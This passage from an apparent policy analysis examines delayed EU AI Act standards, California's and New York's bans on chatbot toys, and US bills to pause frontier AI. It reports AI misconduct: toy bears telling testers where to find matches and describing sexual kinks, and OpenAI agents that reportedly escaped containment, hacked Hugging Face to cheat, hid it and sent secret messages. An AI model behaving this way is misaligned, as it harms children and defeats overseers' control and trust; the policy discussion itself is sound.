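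The standards bodies answer worries about industry influence by pointing to how open the process is. CEN-CENELEC described participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardization and said that a special task group helps underrepresented groups take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission also sends observers to the meetings, who can point out problems early but don't draft the standards. The Commission can later refuse to publish a reference to a standard that does not fit the law.

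An open committee can still favor people whose employers pay them to attend for years. The EU tries to compensate with grants. One program, StandICT, has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all of information technology, or roughly €7,800 each. That could pay for travel and some drafting time, but not a full-time salary. The small drafting group of October 2025 may have made the imbalance worse, because it was open only to experts who were already active. CEN and CENELEC respond that the wider working groups still see each draft and can comment before the public consultation.

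On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, the EU's official watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards organizations develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Industry influence matters more here than in an ordinary trade standard, because when JTC 21 decides how a company should measure bias in a hiring tool, it also helps decide how much discrimination an authority can challenge. EPA had to defend its waste limits in court against both chemical makers and treatment companies, whereas JTC 21 makes similar choices by consensus among its participants.

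### The standards in late 2026

One standard, EN 18286, is finished. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. The maker of the hiring tool can now follow a recognized standard for these procedures, but it still has none for how accurate the tool must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it declares that it "changes everything".

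CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and the Commission published the standard's reference on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month. The draft on risk management went out for consultation in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)), as did the draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, more than eight months after it was due for that step. The catalog entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* forecasts publication on January 12, 2027, just after the end-of-2026 target.

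If the Commission takes about three months to review that standard, as it did with EN 18286, the presumption of conformity will begin in mid-April 2027, giving companies seven and a half months before the Annex III rules start. Under the Commission's original plan, a decision in mid-April would have started the rules in mid-October, about six weeks before the date legislators chose. So the fixed date may make little difference if the remaining standards arrive on a similar schedule. If they slip until late 2027, companies will have almost no time to use them before the rules start.

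Some of the Commission's guidance will also arrive close to the deadline. The amendment gives the Commission until August 1, 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product laws. Its guidance on monitoring systems after they go on sale is due on September 2, three months before the Annex III rules start.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act, which already applies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research notes.

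### The arguments over postponement

Supporters of the delay argue that without it, companies would have spent money on compliance work they might have to redo once the standards appeared. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said legislators had recognized that the Act "cannot work effectively" without standards, guidance and compliance tools. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks supported the delay. Banks can fall under the high-risk rules when they use AI to judge whether people can repay a loan.

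The case for waiting is stronger for a biometric company that would need an outside assessor without a standard than for the maker of a hiring tool, which can assess itself either way. That maker could also have done much of the work without a standard, such as keeping logs and writing instructions. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on measurement, such as accuracy. But a company would then have had to go through the assessment twice, and the delay was supposed to avoid that kind of expense.

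The Commission estimated that its proposal, which included many other changes, would save between €297 million and €433 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements stayed the same. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for those requirements to protect them from a bad hiring tool. EU data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime, though an applicant who suspects a biased rejection may not have the test results needed to prove it.

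The Commission also prepared no impact assessment. It said that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. This is hard to accept, because less than three months later both the Council and Parliament's committees were proposing a different option, fixed dates.

The delay will still have effects after the rules start, because the Act exempts existing systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can keep selling that system without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers could keep buying an older hiring tool indefinitely. The postponement gives companies another 16 months to bring exempt tools to market. Many will probably lose the exemption when they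 redesign their products, since few AI companies can leave a model unchanged for long.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo regards the changes as mostly cosmetic, since companies will eventually face the same demands. On this view, a standard might help a company prove that it complies, but the cost of complying would remain.

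In the same amendment, legislators banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and they did not wait for a standard. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers tools made for this purpose and general image generators that can easily produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those words, so providers must decide for themselves what is adequate and risk a regulator disagreeing. The maker of the hiring tool would have faced the same risk if the high-risk rules had started on time.

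## California's ban on AI chatbot toys until 2031

California's Senate Bill 867 (SB 867) bans chatbot toys for four years and then expires, whether or not anyone has written a safety standard for them. California hasn't asked anyone to write one, unlike the EU, which asked for standards but got them late. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, as Chapter 189 of that year's statutes. The law gives no start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under California's default for non-urgent laws.

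### What counts as a chatbot toy

The ban is two sentences long in the final text on GovBuddy. Under the first, nobody may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one with intent to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The second repeals the ban on January 1, 2031. A toy is any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for children under 16 to play with.

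The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, a 2025 law which regulates these chatbots. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

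A doll with ten recorded phrases is clearly legal. Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, would have been a harder case. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill, the doll sent a child's words to a server, which matched them to one of thousands of scripted lines, and it could refer back to a conversation weeks later. A company might also sell a talking bear that erases its memory after every conversation and argue that it can't sustain a relationship. If a court agreed, the definition would set a crude standard based on memory instead of safety, and the bear could meet it even if it could still tell a child where to find matches.

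No agency enforces the ban. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make stores liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text has no such condition.

### The age limit and the votes

A California State Senate (2025) draft dated December 31 covered toys for children aged 12 or under. By February the limit was under 18, and the last amendment, on August 27, lowered it to under 16. Two weeks earlier, the Assembly had replaced "designed or intended by the manufacturer" with "designed, marketed, or manufactured". The new wording may matter more than the age limit, because a company that prints "16+" on the box but advertises to ten-year-olds can no longer rely on its stated intent.

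The bill had almost no opposition in the legislature. The Senate passed it 39–0 in May and the Assembly 74–1 on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with no votes against.

Newsom had been more skeptical a year earlier. In 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He worried that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using them, according to the Senate committee's analysis. SB 867 is a total ban, but it covers only toys, so a child can still talk to a chatbot on a phone or tablet.

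### What happens in 2031

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, and its other supporters said they wanted time to write rules. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said it would give California "time to get safety standards right", according to Padilla's office.

But SB 867 sets no deadline for those standards and requires no study. If the legislature does nothing more, chatbot toys will become legal again on January 1, 2031, subject to any other laws in force by then.

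As of June 2026, the main California law that applied to chatbot toys was SB 243. A company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A toy bear that described sexual practices in words, or explained how to light a match, might still comply with SB 243.

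The rules will probably be stricter by 2031. On the day he signed the toy ban, Newsom also signed a package of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The Assembly also passed a broader chatbot bill on August 31 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). The April version of that bill would have required companies to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Rules like these could cover toys even if no one has worked out what makes a toy safe for a three-year-old.

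The fixed end date also gives toy companies less reason to help write a standard. Suppose a company would earn $1 million a month selling toys without a standard and $800,000 a month with one. In January 2029, the legislature offers to adopt a standard and lift the ban at once. The company should accept, because it would earn $48 million over the next five years, compared with $36 million if it waited until 2031 and then sold toys without a standard. But if the standard didn't end the ban early, the company would earn only $28.8 million, so it would do better to oppose the standard. SB 867 doesn't lift the ban when a standard is finished, so lawmakers would have to pass another law to offer this deal.

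The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) says the trade group is meanwhile working with its members and outside lawyers on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines". The registered opponents of SB 867 in June were the retailers and the Civil Justice Association of California, which complained that the bill lacked "clear, objective standards" and would invite lawsuits. The Toy Association was not among them. If the state writes no standard for toys, the industry's guidelines may be the most detailed available when the ban ends.

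### New York's ban and other bills

New York also adopted a temporary ban, but its legislators planned for a study. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the five-year ban on November 24, 2026. It covers toys marketed to children aged 12 and under and takes effect after 90 days, too late for the holiday season (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The state attorney general will enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026).

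As introduced in March, New York's bill gave four officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, four years to report on the toys' risks and benefits. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists what they would have to examine, such as emotional dependency, data collection, and whether parents use the parental controls. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the bill that passed as a ban "while a task force studies their developmental impact". On the original timetable, lawmakers would have the report a year before the ban expired. The officials would not have to propose a standard, and the toys would automatically become legal again even without one.

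Oregon and Washington instead passed general rules for AI companions in early 2026. The rules forbid sexually explicit content and restrict designs that encourage emotional dependence, and the Toy Association expects they could apply to toys. The two states' laws suggest that lawmakers didn't need a four-year pause to write at least some of the rules, although it would be hard to test for something like "emotional dependence".

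Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported in June that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died and that Congress had its own bill. The White House has also asked Congress to avoid a patchwork of state AI laws. If Congress overrode state rules on AI in children's products, California's ban could end before 2031. Neither California's ban nor New York's was in force in early December 2026, so nobody could yet have sued over an illegal sale.

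### What the toy tests found

Much of the case for the ban rests on tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. In 2025 it examined four chatbot toys, three of which used some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the Assembly analysis. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, but companies were selling toys built on them for children as young as three.

The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It explained step by step how to strike a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. When a researcher brought up sexual kinks, the bear described several and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Adults asked these questions, so the tests don't measure how often a child would hear such answers.

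Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, notes in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that the safeguards worked at first but failed as conversations went on. He thinks the aftermath is more important. FoloToy withdrew the bear, Kumma, and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules. When FoloToy later put Kumma back on sale, it no longer talked about sex or explained how to light fires. Hinduja argues that public testing got the toy fixed within weeks, without a ban.

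That is good evidence that a company can fix a toy after bad publicity, but PIRG had tested only a few toys. According to Hughes, a PIRG report from November 2026 found toys that discussed explicit topics, told children where they might find matches, and acted upset when a child had to leave. These findings are so similar to the 2025 ones that it is hard to tell how many are new. If other toys were still doing this a year later, the publicity about Kumma had not been enough to fix them.

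Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied how children respond to AI toys, which PIRG had not done. They watched 14 young children play with one of the leading toys. According to Hinduja, a three-year-old told the toy, "I'm sad." The toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot, and asked what to talk about next. The researchers recommended enforceable standards, testing with children before release, and labels listing what a toy records and what ages it was tested for, but they did not call for a ban.

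A study of 14 children can reveal a problem like this, but it is too small to rule out others. If one child in 20 would react badly to a toy, there is almost a 50% chance that none of the 14 would.

### Whether researchers can still study the toys

Hinduja's main objection to SB 867 is that it "removes the conditions under which evidence can be gathered". Researchers can see how a child reacts to a toy in an afternoon, but Hinduja argues that the toys have to be in homes for researchers to learn how a year of ordinary use affects the child's development. The FAA's ban on supersonic flight caused a similar problem.

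SB 867 restricts research less than the FAA's rule did. It doesn't forbid owning or playing with a chatbot toy, and apparently doesn't forbid lending one. A university could buy chatbot teddy bears in Nevada, lend them to families in Sacramento for a year, and compare the children with others who received ordinary teddy bears. Laboratory sessions like the Cambridge one could also continue. Building a new toy for an experiment would be riskier, because the ban also covers manufacture. Researchers could do that work abroad or in states without a ban, where about five-sixths of Americans live.

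They would lose the chance to observe Californians who buy new toys on their own. Parents who volunteer for a study know they are being watched and may supervise their children more closely than other parents do. New York's officials could have the same problem if they have to find out how many parents use the controls on toys that stores can't sell.

The bans could let researchers compare children in California with children in states where the toys are legal, but only if the toys were common in those states. If 2% of children there owned one, and the toys noticeably changed the behavior of one owner in ten, only 0.2% of children there would be affected, and a comparison between states would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

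Companies will also have less reason to pay for long studies while two large markets are closed. But sales alone did not produce the evidence before the bans, when companies could sell these toys freely. Hinduja says researchers still have "very little to offer" on them. Lawmakers could have allowed limited sales by companies that paid for independent studies and shared their data, but SB 867 has no such option.

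Supporters of the ban object to treating customers as research subjects. Gizmodo's *California Could Get a 4-Year Ban on Toys With AI Chatbots* quotes Padilla as saying that children shouldn't be "lab rats" for technology companies. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics said children should not be "the testing ground" for these products. This objection is strong against learning about harm from ordinary sales, where parents may not know the risks and nobody monitors the child, but weaker against a trial that parents have agreed to and researchers can stop.

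Hinduja also objects that the ban treats careful and careless companies the same. A toy that gives parents a transcript of every conversation is just as illegal as one with no parental controls, so companies have less reason to invest in safety. The ban also leaves out the chatbots that children use most. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. But a survey of teenagers doesn't show what is safe for toddlers, and the Assembly analysis points out that a talking toy may be a young child's first contact with the internet.

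LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reported on December 4 that Amazon had taken down most of its listings for the toys. Child advocacy groups had urged the company to stop selling them until they are "proven safe". Even where the toys are legal, having fewer of them in homes may make it harder for researchers to gather the long-term evidence that such proof would need.

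## United States bills to hold back frontier AI until rules exist

California's toy ban covers a single product, but three bills in the U.S. Congress would hold back frontier AI in general, or the data centers it runs in, while the government decides what rules to apply. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

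| Bill | What it would stop | Who would write the criteria | By when | If nobody writes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Deployment of systems above 10^26 operations by developers outside a testing program | Nobody has to; the Energy Department recommends standards to Congress | Recommendations within 360 days | Developers in the program can still deploy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development of systems at or above 10^25 operations; superintelligence permanently | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No date in the sponsors' summary | The pause continues |
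| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Congress | No deadline | The moratorium continues |

### Taking the test without having to pass it

S. 2938 would prohibit anyone from deploying an AI system above its compute threshold unless the developer takes part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests and needs for the program, which can include the system's code, training data and weights (the adjustable numbers that training produces). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

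The bill contains no safety criteria that AI systems would have to meet, though some press reports said it did. Suppose the department's testers find that a new model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. They must give the developer a formal report identifying the risk. If the developer has joined the program and supplied everything the Secretary requested, it can release the model the next day without breaking this law.

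The report could still matter if someone used the model to hurt people, because the victims' lawyers would want to show that the company had known about the danger. But the testing would be classified, and the bill doesn't require the department to publish the results, so customers and victims might never see them.

Because the bill requires participation rather than a passing result, the government could start testing before anyone has decided how much danger is acceptable. The department would have to use the evidence from testing to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days of enactment. Congress could adopt or ignore the recommendations.

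The program would have to open within 90 days, leaving 270 days to test models and write the recommendations. The average delay for agencies in the study of statutory deadlines mentioned earlier was 386 days. If the department were that late, Congress would wait a little over two years for the recommendations.

### What the drafters of S. 2938 left open

The text doesn't define "participate", although the whole restriction depends on it. A company could sign up, release its model the next day and argue that it was participating. The Secretary could reply that a developer participates only once testing is finished, in which case slow testing could delay a release for months. An unanswered request for data would have a similar effect, because a developer that hasn't supplied the data isn't in compliance. Officials could therefore make participation close to an approval process without publishing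 what result they wanted.

The ban has no start date, so it would take effect on enactment, but the department would have up to 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the ban would stop everyone from deploying a covered system until the program opened, even if the department missed its deadline. A court might avoid this by deciding that nobody has to join a program that doesn't exist yet.

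The same problem could return seven years later, when the program ends unless Congress renews it. The sunset covers only the program, so if Congress let the program lapse without repealing the ban, no one could legally deploy a covered system under a strict reading.

The bill doesn't exempt models that are already on sale, and a company arguably deploys its chatbot again every day that customers use it. The duty to participate starts well before release. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to begin training a model for commercial use, if the training run is above the threshold. Staying out of the program is itself a violation, so a company that kept such a model for its own staff might still have to join.

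The minimum fine of $1 million a day may be too low to make a large company cooperate. A company earning $20 million a day from a new model could refuse to hand over the weights, pay the fine and keep 95% of that revenue. But the bill sets no maximum, so the company couldn't count on paying only the minimum.

The testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, such as a system behaving contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replied in English after its developer had told it to use French would technically count, and so would one that disabled its own shutdown switch. The department would have to separate these cases before Congress could learn much about danger from its figures.

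### A pause until a new department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a placeholder ban on "advanced" AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938, so the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach it in less than 12 days.

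The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

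*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, leaves the safety rules to the new agency, with a board of experts to advise it, and gives the agency no deadline. MeriTalk reported instead that the pause would last until Congress established the rules.

Because the pause ends when the department is ready, any delay in hiring or rulemaking would extend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and a federal rule typically takes another one to two years. If the new department took as long, the pause would last two or three years.

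The "fully staffed" condition could be difficult to meet. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, and a president who opposed the law could leave the senior posts empty. At most agencies that would weaken regulation, but here it would prolong the ban, so companies that wanted to train new models would have to lobby the president to appoint their regulators. This is how a hammer provision is supposed to work. However, a president who wanted the pause to last could also leave the posts empty.

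The penalties are much harsher than a fine of $1 million a day. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

The pause would also make some evidence harder to gather because it covers development, whereas S. 2938 restricts only deployment. Researchers could presumably keep studying existing models, which they still have plenty to learn about. But the department would have to write rules for more powerful systems without having one to test. The FAA had a similar difficulty with quiet supersonic aircraft that nobody had built.

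### What the permanent ban might cover

The ban on superintelligence would remain after the rules were finished, so a company would need to know which systems it covers. According to Stan, it would cover any system that outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, and any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, though only so that the department can assess how close AI systems are to it. Under that definition, a system must match or exceed people in most domains, operate autonomously for long periods, and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The Sanders-Casar bill's definition requires only that a system exceed people in most domains.

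The sponsors' September 3 summary was broader still, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The summary didn't specify whether the comparison was with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. Leading models may already beat an average adult at most written tasks, so the ban could apply to products that companies already sell if the average adult is the standard.

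Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reported. These include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some existing systems might already have some of these characteristics. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

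A company might be able to save such a system by changing it. The sponsors want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The agency would then need a way to check that those capabilities were gone. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

### The data-center moratorium

S. 4214 would restrict data center construction instead of AI models. As soon as it became law, companies would have to stop building or upgrading AI data centers, including half-finished ones. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or the dense power supply that AI chips need. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 megawatts could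 power about 14,000 chips.

Existing data centers could keep running. But the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. Established companies would still have an advantage over newcomers, because they would own nearly all the computing capacity. They could keep training models on it, and better training methods could make those models more capable without new buildings.

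To end the moratorium, Congress itself would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that the government reviews and approves AI products before release. The laws would also have to include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the wealth it creates. Under these laws, future data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

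Some of these conditions would be hard to meet. Almost any large data center would add a little to climate change if its grid still relied on gas plants, and a law that prevented AI from displacing workers would have to restrict how employers use the technology.

However, one Congress can't stop a later one from changing its laws, so a future Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of the listed conditions. The requirement that Congress lift the moratorium expressly would have more practical effect. Without it, a data-center company could argue in court that a new AI safety law had satisfied the list and ended the moratorium automatically.

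Both houses and the president would have to agree to lift the moratorium, unless Congress had enough votes to override a veto. Under the Senate's current rules, most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could usually keep the moratorium in place. The ISA has a similar problem with its Mining Code.

The bill sets no fine for building illegally. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, noise, emissions and workers' pay.

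Another section would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The United States itself would not have such laws when the ban took effect. On a strict reading, the EU wouldn't qualify either, since the AI Act lets many providers check their own high-risk systems and doesn't deal with union jobs in data centers. The ban would therefore at first cover nearly every country.

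Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented the moratorium as a way to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

### Proposals without a pause

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on voluntary review of AI models and doesn't require developers to get government clearance before release. A voluntary review doesn't need pass criteria, because a company that dislikes the result can release its model anyway. S. 2938 would require companies to take part but still let them ignore the result.

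In the same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed mandatory testing with a power to block releases. An official with that power would have to decide which test results justified blocking a release, assuming the tests were reliable enough to support that decision. If no criteria existed by the first dispute, officials would have to develop them while judging a particular model, much as the FDA did with flavored e-cigarettes.

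The effect of such a power would also depend on whether a company may release its model while testing continues. A slow review would work like a ban if the company must wait for an answer, but would help the company if it may release the model unless an official objects. Anthropic already tests its own models and promised in 2023 to pause or delay them if its safeguards fell behind, so mandatory testing might burden it less than it would burden a competitor that tests very little.

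Two bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would instead rely on emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, internal use or deployment of a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a somewhat narrower power, mainly over deployment. Developers would not have to wait for a standard, but the government would have to notice a danger in time to stop it.

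A third alternative would leave the decision to companies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, Common Dreams reported, but lawmakers could later use them as a starting point for a mandatory law.

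### The case for stopping first

The sponsors of the superintelligence bill argue that AI companies have already shown they can't control their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that in the OpenAI incident the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, but have done nothing meaningful to back up those promises.

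Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is true at least of airliners, which need government approval before they can carry passengers.

Some AI company employees agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) includes both statements and describes a number of current employees as supporters. It is unclear from these statements how many of their colleagues share the worry.

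The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, makes a more general argument. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. People usually write safety standards by observing some harm and then setting a limit, but they can't do this for a harm that nobody survives.

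With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million lives in expectation. That would justify a very expensive pause, but only if the pause lowered the risk. If it merely moved the same work to a less careful country, it would increase the risk.

MIRI's proposed agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research until people had developed proper safeguards, possibly for decades, while the Sanders-Casar pause might take two or three years. S. 2938 is far weaker than either, but Abecassis, a member of MIRI's technical governance team, called it an "exciting step" when speaking personally. Someone who wants a much stricter law later could reasonably support S. 2938 because it would produce evidence and build government expertise.

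The findings in S. 4214 quote two earlier appeals that differ over how a pause should end. In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A later statement, supported by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. Six months could have passed without anyone learning how to make AI safe, while a prohibition that requires consensus could last indefinitely if a sizable minority of scientists remained unconvinced.

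### The case against

The most serious objection to the Sanders-Casar pause is that it would bind only developers under American law. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of a foreign competitor and the pause lasts two and a half years. If the competitor keeps working at the same speed, it will catch up after a year and lead for the remaining 18 months. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

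Sanders and Casar would have the government pursue an international ban and use export controls to slow other countries. But Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. S. 4214's findings cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as supporters of a pause or slowdown, but both made their support depend on other countries doing the same, which supports the critics' position.

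Supporters can reply that winning the race would be worthless if nobody could control the resulting AI. This reply is persuasive if AI is likely to escape control no matter who builds it, and less so if the main danger is a hostile government using AI that works as intended. The two sides partly disagree about which of these is more likely.

People who share the sponsors' worries disagree about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. But according to Roll Call, he favored "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the United States and China.

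A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and also stop harmless work. A research group that used 10^25 operations to train a model that only designs proteins would have to wait for the new department. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, but the threshold doesn't distinguish medical uses from others.

S. 2938 would have lower economic costs, but it would create a security problem. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their model weights if the Secretary asked, and anyone who stole the weights could run the models without the developers' safeguards. A thief who broke into the department might get several companies' best models. Still, the department is a better choice than most because it has long experience protecting nuclear weapons secrets.

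Companies might also hesitate to be candid. The testing program would have to develop options for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". A developer that volunteered alarming results could therefore help make the case for nationalizing it. The developer would still have to supply what the Secretary requested, but officials can only request information that they know or suspect exists.

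### Prospects in late 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026, and it appears not to have moved since. S. 4214 went to the same committee and also appears to have stalled. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no number when its sponsors released it on September 23, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. All unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

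The Trump administration has continued with voluntary measures. In late September, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration also created a task force under Jay Clayton to consider possible regulations and safeguards (*US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence*, IANS, 2026).

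*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI laboratories to report incidents. If the 120 days began in mid-October, they will end in mid-February 2027. AI companies can keep training and releasing models in the meantime, so they lose nothing under federal law if the task force is late.

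## Anthropic's safety levels: a company's promise to meet limits it had not defined

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promise that Sanders and Casar accuse the company of failing to back up. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. It had not yet decided what measures the most dangerous models would require. The policy was voluntary, so nobody could fine the company for ignoring it.

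### How the levels worked

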